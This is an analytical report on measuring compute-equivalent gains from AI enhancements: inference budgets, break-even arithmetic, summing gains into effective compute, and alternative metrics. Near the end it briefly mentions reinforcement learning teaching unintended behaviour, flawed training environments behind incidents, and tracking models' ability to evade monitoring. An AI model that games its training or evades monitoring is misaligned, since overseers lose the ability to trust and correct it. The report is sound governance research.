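Agents can use far more inference compute than models that answer a question once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much of that compute is useful. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the limit on tokens per attempt, summarised earlier work when an agent's context grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions. In half of the runs, they told the agent whether each submission was right.

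| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Multiple | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 | 0.3 |
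| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 | 0.3 |

The gains are hard to compare without the token multiples. TerminalBench and HealthBench both show small gains, but TerminalBench's came from only 1.4 times as many tokens, and scores were still rising at the limit for all six models. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times as many tokens. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems.

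These results don't give exchange rates with training compute, since McFadyen and colleagues did not vary it. Converting 11.7 points into a CEG would require knowing how many points plain models gain on the same problems from more training compute.

The starting budget matters as much as the final one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the two benchmarks where the table shows little left to gain. The gains in the table are small because McFadyen and colleagues started from budgets that already captured most of that improvement. An enhancement that supplies more tokens would have a large CEG measured from 1 million tokens and a small one measured from their starting budgets.

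The effect is larger for long tasks. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so an inference multiplier measured on one generation may not hold for the next.

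### Where the exchange stops

Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to be right. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, then 100 attempts include a correct answer about 63 per cent of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the figure falls to 1 per cent, and if it never succeeds, more attempts won't help. Snell and colleagues saw this on their hardest problems, where extra inference had very little effect and more pretraining was a better use of compute.

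Generating a correct answer among many samples helps only if the system can also select it. AlphaCode discarded more than 99 per cent of its programs because they failed the example tests, and without that filter, additional samples did not improve its score. The filter still let through many incorrect programs. With a million samples, the 41B model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests on 92 per cent of problems, but its ten submissions solved only about a third of the problems.

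A learned checker can fail in other ways. When Snell and colleagues used a verifier trained on GPT-4's solutions, it gave high ratings to wrong answers that their PaLM 2 models easily produced. Their revision model also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into incorrect ones, so revision was risky without a good way to choose among the versions. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where extra inference helps more than extra training only if the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

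With feedback from outside the model, extra inference compute can keep improving results for longer. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. Choosing the best of several attempts solved 80 per cent of them with 1,000 tokens and about the same with 5,000. Repeatedly using feedback to improve the program solved 58 per cent with 1,000 tokens, 93 per cent with 5,000 and about 98 per cent with 20,000. Each task accounts for almost 7 percentage points, so only the large differences mean much.

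McFadyen and colleagues found the same dependence on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a user without an answer key would get, because the agent got credit if any of its submissions was correct, while the user would have to choose one. A CEG that relies on such scoring applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, such as formal proofs or code with good tests.

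### A break-even calculation

Suppose a plain model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and an enhancement has a CEG of 10 but multiplies inference compute by 10. The alternative is to train a compute-optimal model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which scores the same without the enhancement. The enhanced model takes less compute to train but more to run, so the larger model eventually uses less compute in total. The break-even point depends on the number of baseline answer tokens, which are the tokens either model would write without the enhancement.

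1. Find the model sizes. With 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². The smaller model has √(10²⁵/120) ≈ 289 billion parameters, and the larger has √(10²⁶/120) ≈ 913 billion.
2. Find the cost of a token, at 2 operations per parameter. It is 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the smaller model and 1.83 × 10¹² for the larger, a ratio of √10, or about 3.2.
3. Add the enhancement. At 10 times the inference compute, each baseline token costs the smaller model 5.77 × 10¹² FLOP.
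4. Subtract to find how much the larger model saves on each baseline token: 5.77 × 10¹² − 1.83 × 10¹² ≈ 3.95 × 10¹² FLOP.
5. Find the extra training compute for the larger model: 10²⁶ − 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
6. Divide: 9 × 10²⁵ / 3.95 × 10¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³ tokens.

At 23 trillion baseline tokens, each option has used about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Villalobos and Atkinson use the example of 300 million people who each ask one question a day and get 1,000 tokens in reply. At that rate, the larger model would have used less compute in total after about 76 days. A research group that needs a million answers would never get near the break-even point.

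The model sizes agree with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which recommends about 280 billion parameters for 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), later work found that the best ratio is closer to 25 tokens per parameter. Using that ratio moves the break-even point only slightly, to 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens.

For other values, with C and N as the smaller model's training compute and parameters, the formula is

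break-even tokens = (g − 1) × C / (2N × (k − √g))

The inference multiplier k has a much larger effect than the ratio of tokens to parameters. For the same gain of 10:

| Inference multiplier | Break-even (baseline tokens) | Time at 300 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 or less | never | never |
| 5 | 8.5 × 10¹³ | 9 months |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 11 weeks |
| 30 | 5.8 × 10¹² | 19 days |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 5 days |

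Uncertainty in the CEG also makes the break-even point uncertain. At 10 times the inference compute, the break-even point would be 0.9 × 10¹³ tokens if the true gain were 5, and 11 × 10¹³ tokens if it were 30. Few published CEGs are precise enough to rule out either gain.

The calculation assumes that every answer uses the enhancement. If only one answer in ten uses it, the average multiplier is 1.9, and the smaller model uses less total compute however many answers it generates. The calculation also ignores the option of training a smaller model on more text than is optimal. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 40 per cent a year relative to the compute-optimal size. A rival model of this kind takes more compute to train but less to run.

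### Reporting the multiplier with the gain

Researchers should always report a CEG with its inference multiplier, as in "a gain of 10 at 10 times the inference compute". They should also give the plain model's inference budget and say whether they measured the multiplier in tokens or operations. If the enhancement uses a verifier, a search or a second model, the multiplier should include that compute too.

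When users can choose the number of samples or how long the model thinks, a curve of CEG against inference budget is better than a single figure. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both recommend plotting benchmark scores this way. Rankings can also depend on the budget. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, the leading agent changed with the spending limit per run.

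It also helps to plot the plain model at the same inference budgets, for example by taking a majority vote over as many samples as the enhanced model uses. The difference between the two curves is the technique's contribution. The survey's estimate for process supervision already compares systems at equal inference budgets. Both verifiers selected from the same number of solutions, so the gain of about 8 came with an inference multiplier of 1.

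## Deciding whether a gain can be added to effective compute

Forecasters, developers and regulators often want one total for everything that has made a model better. The usual candidate is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times as much compute as the old one, and better methods make each operation worth three of the old ones. Effective compute has then grown 30-fold. Forecasters usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, and count in orders of magnitude, one for each factor of ten:

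log₁₀ 10 + log₁₀ 3 ≈ 1 + 0.48 = 1.48

A CEG is also a factor on training compute, but adding it to the sum gives a meaningful total only if all three factors refer to the same kind of performance. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 would bring the total to about 2.18 orders of magnitude, or 150-fold.

### Who has counted post-training

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must test its models for dangerous capabilities. In the first version (2023), Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, so better fine-tuning raised a model's effective compute. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. But Anthropic suggested tracking the increase with measures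 such as loss on a test set, which tools and scaffolds may not lower.

In the 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the factor of four but applied it to automated tests in the areas of risk. It also required new testing once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Both versions had a separate, time-based trigger for post-training.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projects that physical compute and more efficient algorithms will each add about half an order of magnitude a year. His third driver of progress is "unhobbling", which means using human feedback, chain of thought, tools and scaffolds to release abilities a model already has. He cites the 2023 survey's range of 5 to 30 for such techniques but leaves them out of his numerical total. He concedes that their gains are hard to put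 on the same scale, and says only that they are at least roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms.

### The conditions for adding logarithms

Suppose the new model also gets a verifier with a CEG of 5 and a reasoning prompt with a CEG of 4. Multiplying all the factors gives 10 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 600, or 2.78 orders of magnitude. This total is correct if all the factors come from the same benchmark, the gains are the same at every model size, the enhancements don't affect each other, and no improvement is counted twice. In each row of the table, only one of these conditions fails.

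| Condition | Problem in the example | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | The prompt's 4 comes from logic puzzles; on the mathematics benchmark used for the rest, it is worth 1 | 150 |
| Constant gain | The verifier's 5 comes from the old, smaller model; on the new one it is worth 2 | 240 |
| No interaction | The verifier and the prompt mostly fix the same mistakes, so together they are worth 6, not 20 | 180 |
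| No double counting of data | The 3 comes from worked solutions in the new pretraining text, and the prompt's 4 compares the new model with a plain one trained on the old text | 200 |
| No double counting of inference | The 10 is growth in all compute, including longer answers; training compute grew only fivefold | 300 |

All these mistakes make the total too high, but 600 could also be too low, because an enhancement may help larger models more, or two enhancements may work well only together. A web browser, for instance, is more useful to a model that can plan a search.

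Gains that change with scale also make it hard to tell where progress came from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, points out that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a developer who switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger would seem to keep improving its algorithms. Similarly, if a verifier's CEG rises from 5 to 15 because the base model has grown, nobody has improved the verifier. A forecaster who extrapolates that rise as post-training progress would count the growth of training runs twice.

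The essay also describes double counting that involves hardware. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed, buys more chips, and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms and also counts the new chips at the full 60 per cent, it counts the same improvement twice. The essay's author suspects that this partly explains an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic gains amount to about fourfold a year. The author is guessing as an outsider and admits to having no experience of training language models.

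It is also easy to find factors that multiply to a known total. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay splits this 600-fold saving into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. These factors multiply to exactly 600, but the author offers the split only as a plausible example, and many others would fit. The data factor would probably also differ if the models were matched on loss rather than test scores.

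### Measuring enhancements together

To find out whether two enhancements interact, a researcher needs four scores from the same base model: with neither enhancement, with each one alone, and with both. The plain curve converts the last three scores into CEGs, and the interaction is

CEG of both / (CEG of A × CEG of B)

If the result is 1, the logarithms add. In the table's example, the result is 6/20, or 0.3, so adding the logarithms overstates the total by about half an order of magnitude.

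Gains can also be measured in a chain, each on top of the last. Suppose that adding B to a model with A is worth a factor of 4. A model with compute C and both enhancements then matches a model with compute 4C and A alone. To find the plain model that matches both, we need A's gain at 4C rather than C. The product of the two gains is therefore exact if B's gain is measured on a model that already has A, and A's gain is measured at 4C. If A's gain is the same at every scale, it can be measured at any scale.

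Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined CEG of several enhancements for the same task is much lower than the product of their separate CEGs. They couldn't test this because few papers report results for enhancements both separately and together. But multiplying their own figures without limit gives absurd results. Toolformer (20), solved examples (26), chain of thought (9), LATS (10), the GSM8K verifier (26), Minerva's scientific papers (5) and Orca's explanations (10) multiply to about 61 million, and most of these figures are lower bounds.

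The highest CEGs in the survey belong to combinations of enhancements: Minerva with majority voting, WebGPT with a choice among several answers, and InstructGPT. Davidson and colleagues take this as weak evidence that combining enhancements is effective. They are right to be cautious, since these cases also have the longest extrapolations or the flattest baselines. They also report a gain of 30 for Minerva's combination on the easier science and mathematics benchmarks in their discussion, although their fitted estimates for those benchmarks are 6 and 12.

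Adding techniques one after another reveals little about what each contributes. When DeepMind added six techniques to AlphaCode's 1B model in sequence, the share of problems solved went from 6.7 per cent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2. The fourth technique seems to account for 3.8 of the 5.5 points gained, and the sixth seems to do slight harm. The sixth might have looked useful if it had been added earlier, because more mistakes would have been left for it to correct. Also, a change of about one point amounts to only one problem.

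### InstructGPT and the figure of 3,900

OpenAI made InstructGPT by first fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following instructions. It then trained a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rated highly. Human judges evaluated each version by comparing its answers with those of a fixed reference model.

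Davidson and colleagues found that the demonstrations improved a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. Reinforcement learning then improved the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two bounds gives the total of 3,900. (A footnote multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520, apparently a remnant of an earlier estimate.)

The ratio of 130 matches GPT-3's 175B and 1.3B sizes, and the ratio of 30 matches 175B and 6B. If those were the models compared, the 1.3B model with both steps beat the 175B model that had only the demonstrations. Multiplying the two gains requires knowing how much demonstrations help at 175B. Measuring that would mean comparing the 175B model trained on demonstrations with a plain model of more than 5 trillion parameters, which OpenAI did not have. The figure of 3,900 therefore assumes that the gain from demonstrations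 is as large at 175B as at 6B. Without this assumption, the comparisons support a combined gain of at least about 130, as long as the demonstrations did not make the 175B model worse.

Judges' ratings are also a poor basis for a CEG. According to Davidson and colleagues, a good prompt alone improved GPT-3's ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Including the prompt in the product would raise the total to 130 × 30 × 130, or about 507,000, making the 1.3B model equivalent to a plain model with 660 trillion parameters. More likely, judges' ratings of plain GPT-3 hardly rose with size, so almost any change in behaviour beat a larger model. Davidson and colleagues also call the measure overly optimistic, since InstructGPT was trained to please such judges.

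On other tests, the gain is smaller or absent:

| Test | CEG | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' preferences | above 3,900 | 3.6 |
| TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests | above 130 | 2.1 |
| Many other language benchmarks | about 1 | 0 |

A forecaster can therefore justify adding anywhere from 0 to 3.6 orders of magnitude to effective compute for InstructGPT by choosing the test. If the other gains in the sum were measured by pretraining loss or general language benchmarks, a consistent forecaster would add close to 0. That would leave out the technique's main benefit, which was to make GPT-3 far more useful to people who gave it instructions.

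### Forecasting the gain on an "average task"

A forecast needs to cover many enhancements and many tasks. In 2024, Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI on risk assessment, extended the 2023 survey to estimate how post-training gains grow over time. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become after its developer releases it openly or someone steals it, since others can keep adding enhancements to the same base model for years.

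They estimated very rough growth rates but concluded that the data were too thin for a good forecast. They list problems with the CEG itself, many uninformed parameter estimates, and reliance on an "average task" that they call ill-defined. The last problem would remain even with perfect measurements. Suppose an enhancement has a CEG of 100 on one task in ten and 1 on the others. The median gain is 1, the geometric mean is 1.6, and the arithmetic mean is 10.9. Changing the list of tasks would change both means and perhaps the median.

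Eli and Joel recommend experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. For risk assessment, these are better than refining the average gain, because a stolen model that has become much better at one dangerous task is a serious problem even if its average gain is close to 1.

### One number or separate accounts

The best argument for a combined figure is that leaving out post-training treats its contribution as zero, which is certainly wrong. A forecaster who projects only compute and pretraining methods will underestimate progress if post-training keeps improving.

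Safety buffers raise the same issue. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model just short of the trigger could be scaled up by nearly a factor of four before the next test. That leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for gains not counted in effective compute. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 on the dangerous task would exceed that margin, unless the tests Anthropic also ran every three months caught the change in time.

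Regulators also find a single quantity convenient. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), pretraining compute suited them because large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and because scaling laws roughly predict what a run will produce. A threshold in effective compute would extend this approach to models that improve in other ways.

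Post-training enhancements leave a regulator much less to track than training does. Davidson and colleagues point out that a system for monitoring large numbers of chips would miss enhancements that use as little compute as most of those in their survey. Many people can also apply enhancements to a model after its release. A regulator can check a developer's training compute against its chips and electricity use, but would have to take most of the post-training factor on trust.

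Adding the factors also hides whether a total of 2 orders of magnitude came from 100 times more training compute or from a CEG of 100 on mathematics alone. A developer knows its own training compute accurately, while many CEGs are uncertain by a factor of three or more.

A safety buffer can be expressed in task success rates instead of units of compute. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and setting the alarm at a lower level of success. They report that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. The right size for this margin still depends on how much future enhancements might add, but evidence for that can come from the dangerous tasks themselves.

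If someone needs a total in units of compute, measuring it directly is safer than adding up separate gains. A developer can test the finished system, with all its enhancements, on a named benchmark and estimate how much training compute a model without them would need to match its score. The result includes all interactions between the enhancements and counts nothing twice, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

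### The exchange over pretraining loss in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic recently published data on how far pretraining alone can account for progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks most other techniques draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

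OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki notes that chain of thought doesn't lower perplexity. A measure based on loss therefore gives chain of thought a gain of 1, even if it improves the model's answers.

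METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the trend two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Denain was also an author of the 2023 survey. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI had included in its data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

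Converting these losses into effective compute requires an uncertain estimate of how much loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, as the 2023 survey assumed, that fall was 0.08. If that rate held, the further fall of 0.15 to the model at 0.76 would correspond to about 75 times as much compute. If GPT-4 instead took 30 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the factor would be about 590. The true curve probably flattens as loss falls, which would raise both figures. Both figures would measure effective compute for predicting OpenAI's code, not for doing any task.

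The flat part of the trend is more informative about post-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. It also warns that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, too. The flatness may therefore be partly an artefact, but the models improved so much in those years that pretraining loss clearly does not reflect a large part of the progress.

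On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. It doesn't register reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and Anthropic's internal capability scores for several models:

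| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | see above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | see above | 140 |

Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not the values. Among OpenAI's models, o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

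These figures also almost let us test whether gains add. GPT-4o is the plain model, GPT-4.5 has better pretraining, and o3 has reasoning training. Better pretraining added 10 points and reasoning training added 22, so if the two don't interact, a model with both should score 159. The table has no such model. GPT-5.5 has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, but its post-training is newer than o3's, so a score above 159 could come from better post-training as easily as from an interaction.

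Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) provides broader evidence from open models. It predicts the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open reasoning models by adding a term for the base model's loss and a term for the finished model's release date, and this equation explains 90 per cent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the overall trend of 13.3 points a year for the best open models (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent). The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of code distorts its curve.

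The good fit suggests that, on a broad index, the effects of pretraining and everything else can be estimated separately and added reasonably well. It doesn't show that the CEGs of individual enhancements can be added. Release date is a proxy for all the changes that loss doesn't capture, including better post-training and longer reasoning, and 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate interaction. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or to a world with a limit on loss, where developers would put more effort into post-training.

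If it does apply, limiting loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Developers might also evade the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that laboratories could use their time under a limit to find better training methods.

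The third drawback Kaplan raises is a reason to track the gains separately even if they add perfectly. He thinks reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour, and 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. A limit on total effective compute would treat a tenfold gain from reinforcement learning the same as a tenfold gain from pretraining, although the risks may differ. Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

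## Choosing another measure of an enhancement's gain

To calculate a CEG, an evaluator needs plain models of several sizes, figures for their training compute, and a benchmark on which scores rise with compute. Often at least one of these is missing, or the evaluator wants to know something else, such as whether the enhancement is worth its price. In July 2026, METR reviewed the ways to measure an AI agent's ability, and most of them can also measure an enhancement's gain.

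The review starts from two curves, which show an agent's score, s_A(x), and a person's score, s_H(x), after using an amount x of a resource. The resource can be money, tokens or time. To measure an enhancement, one adds a third curve for the same agent with the enhancement. The vertical distance between the two agent curves is the gain in score, and the horizontal distance is the amount of the resource saved. A CEG is also a horizontal distance, but on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis.

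### Measures based on scores

The simplest measures need only the success rate without the enhancement (p) and with it (p*), ideally measured on the same questions. The last one also needs a record of spending.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100 × (p* − p) | How many more tasks in a hundred succeed? | Near the floor and the ceiling, where a point means something different |
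| Change in log-odds | ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) | How much did the odds of success grow? | At scores of 0 or 100 per cent, where it is infinite |
| Share of errors removed | (p* − p)/(1 − p) | What fraction of the failures disappeared? | At low scores, and on benchmarks with faulty questions |
| Score at a fixed budget | Enhanced score minus plain score at the same x | What does the enhancement add for the same spending? | Where scores are still rising at that budget |

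The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which model gains more. Suppose an enhancement raises a weak model's score from 90 to 98 per cent and a strong model's from 99 to 99.9. The weak model gains 8 points and the strong one 0.9, but the enhancement removes 80 per cent of the weak model's errors and 90 per cent of the strong one's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the metric alone can determine whether the gap between models seems to shrink or grow, and asks analysts to check that it fits their purpose. For a job of 100 steps that must all succeed, the share of errors removed is a better guide than points, because the strong model's chance of finishing rises more, from 37 to 90 per cent, compared with almost nothing to 13 per cent for the weak model.

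The share of errors removed is sensitive to faulty questions. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent removes half of the errors if a perfect score is possible, but 71 per cent of the avoidable errors if faulty questions limit the achievable score to 97 per cent.

If the baseline curve is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 100 per cent, the logarithm of the CEG is the change in log-odds divided by the curve's steepness. Ranking several enhancements of one model on one benchmark by their change in log-odds therefore gives the same order as ranking them by CEG, and it requires no compute figures. The change in log-odds can't replace the CEG for comparisons between benchmarks, because the steepness differs.

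A fixed budget works well if scores level off at a modest budget. If they don't, the gain depends on the budget chosen, as a CEG does. Some evaluators deliberately choose a low budget. METR cites the UK AI Security Institute, which caps its agents at 2.5 million tokens in one comparison because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate time horizons.

### Measures based on cost

An evaluator can also fix the score and compare the spending needed to reach it. If the plain agent needs $50 to solve 60 per cent of a benchmark and the enhanced one needs $20, the enhancement cuts the cost by a factor of 2.5. This comparison requires scores at several levels of spending. Like the CEG, the measure has no finite value if the plain agent never reaches the target score.

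Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, instead calculate the expected cost of one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = c / p

where c is the cost of an attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. An attempt that costs $0.10 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time gives a cost-of-pass of $2. The evaluator needs repeated attempts at each problem, token counts and prices. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite, so Erol and colleagues also include the cost of hiring a human expert and take whichever option is cheaper for each problem.

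An enhancement lowers the cost-of-pass only if it multiplies the success rate by more than it multiplies the cost. No success rate can exceed 100 per cent, so an enhancement that triples the cost can't lower the cost-of-pass on a problem that the plain model solves at least a third of the time.

Majority voting with three answers can't cut the expected cost of a correct answer on any problem. If a single answer is correct with probability p, the vote succeeds with probability p + p² − p³, even when no two wrong answers agree and ties are broken at random. That is at most 1.25 times p, for three times the cost. Erol and colleagues found no saving from voting on any of six datasets. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, cut the cost by 25 per cent on GPQA Diamond and by 7 per cent on a test of social bias, but not on the other four. TALE-EP, which has the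 model predict a token budget and then keep to it, cut the cost by 67 per cent on GSM8K and 50 per cent on GPQA Diamond. A technique like this can save users money without raising the score, so it can be valuable even if its CEG is only 1.

The same data give a rough price for early reasoning training, if OpenAI's o1 is taken as the reasoning counterpart of GPT-4o. These are the average costs of a correct answer when a human expert takes over wherever that is cheaper:

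| Dataset | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.0023 | $0.019 |
| GSM8K | $0.17 | $0.22 |
| MATH-500 | $0.96 | $0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | $14.07 | $8.07 |
| AIME 2024 | $14.01 | $2.85 |

On competition mathematics, o1 cut the cost by a factor of nearly five, but on addition, where GPT-4o rarely failed, it raised the cost eightfold. These prices include whatever profit OpenAI chose to make on each model. They also go out of date quickly. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest available cost on MATH-500 halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025.

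The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer at no cost and stop there, which is unrealistic for a legal memo. METR mentions a more realistic calculation from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work. This calculation adds the time an expert needs to review the model's answer and, if the answer isn't good enough, the time to do the job by hand.

### Measures based on human work

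Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The standard calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time t rises:

log-odds of success = b × (log h − log t)

Here h is the horizon and b is the steepness. An enhancement's gain is the ratio of the enhanced horizon to the plain one. The evaluator needs tasks of widely varying length and the time skilled people take to complete each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times are probably too long, because the testers know less about each task than a professional would about similar work in their own job. If all the times are too long by the same factor, the error cancels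 in the ratio.

However, equal ratios don't always represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A weak enhancement can look strong in the 2-to-30-minute range, just as it can have a huge CEG on a benchmark where plain scores barely rise.

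The measure also becomes imprecise once a model can do nearly all the tasks. In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to a nearly saturated set of tasks. An enhancement that doubled the horizon would be hard to detect with an interval this wide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

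A horizon on test tasks also does not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

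A time horizon counts each task as passed or failed and doesn't specify how much the agent may spend. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon to address both problems. It is the largest budget x at which the agent scores at least as well as a person with the same budget, s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). The method suits tasks with a continuous score and fairly steady progress.

METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1 per cent speed-up takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from a record set in March 2026, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent improvements disappeared when METR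 retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record. At METR's rate, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2 per cent. The Decoder notes that the test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experiment compared models, but the same procedure would work for a scaffold or a verifier, by comparing the agent's horizons with and without it. The estimate of human costs is rough, though METR expects an error in it to affect the ranking of agents less than it affects the dollar figures. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so an enhancement that only reduced the number of wasted experiments could save a lot of money, but METR thinks it would hardly change the horizon.

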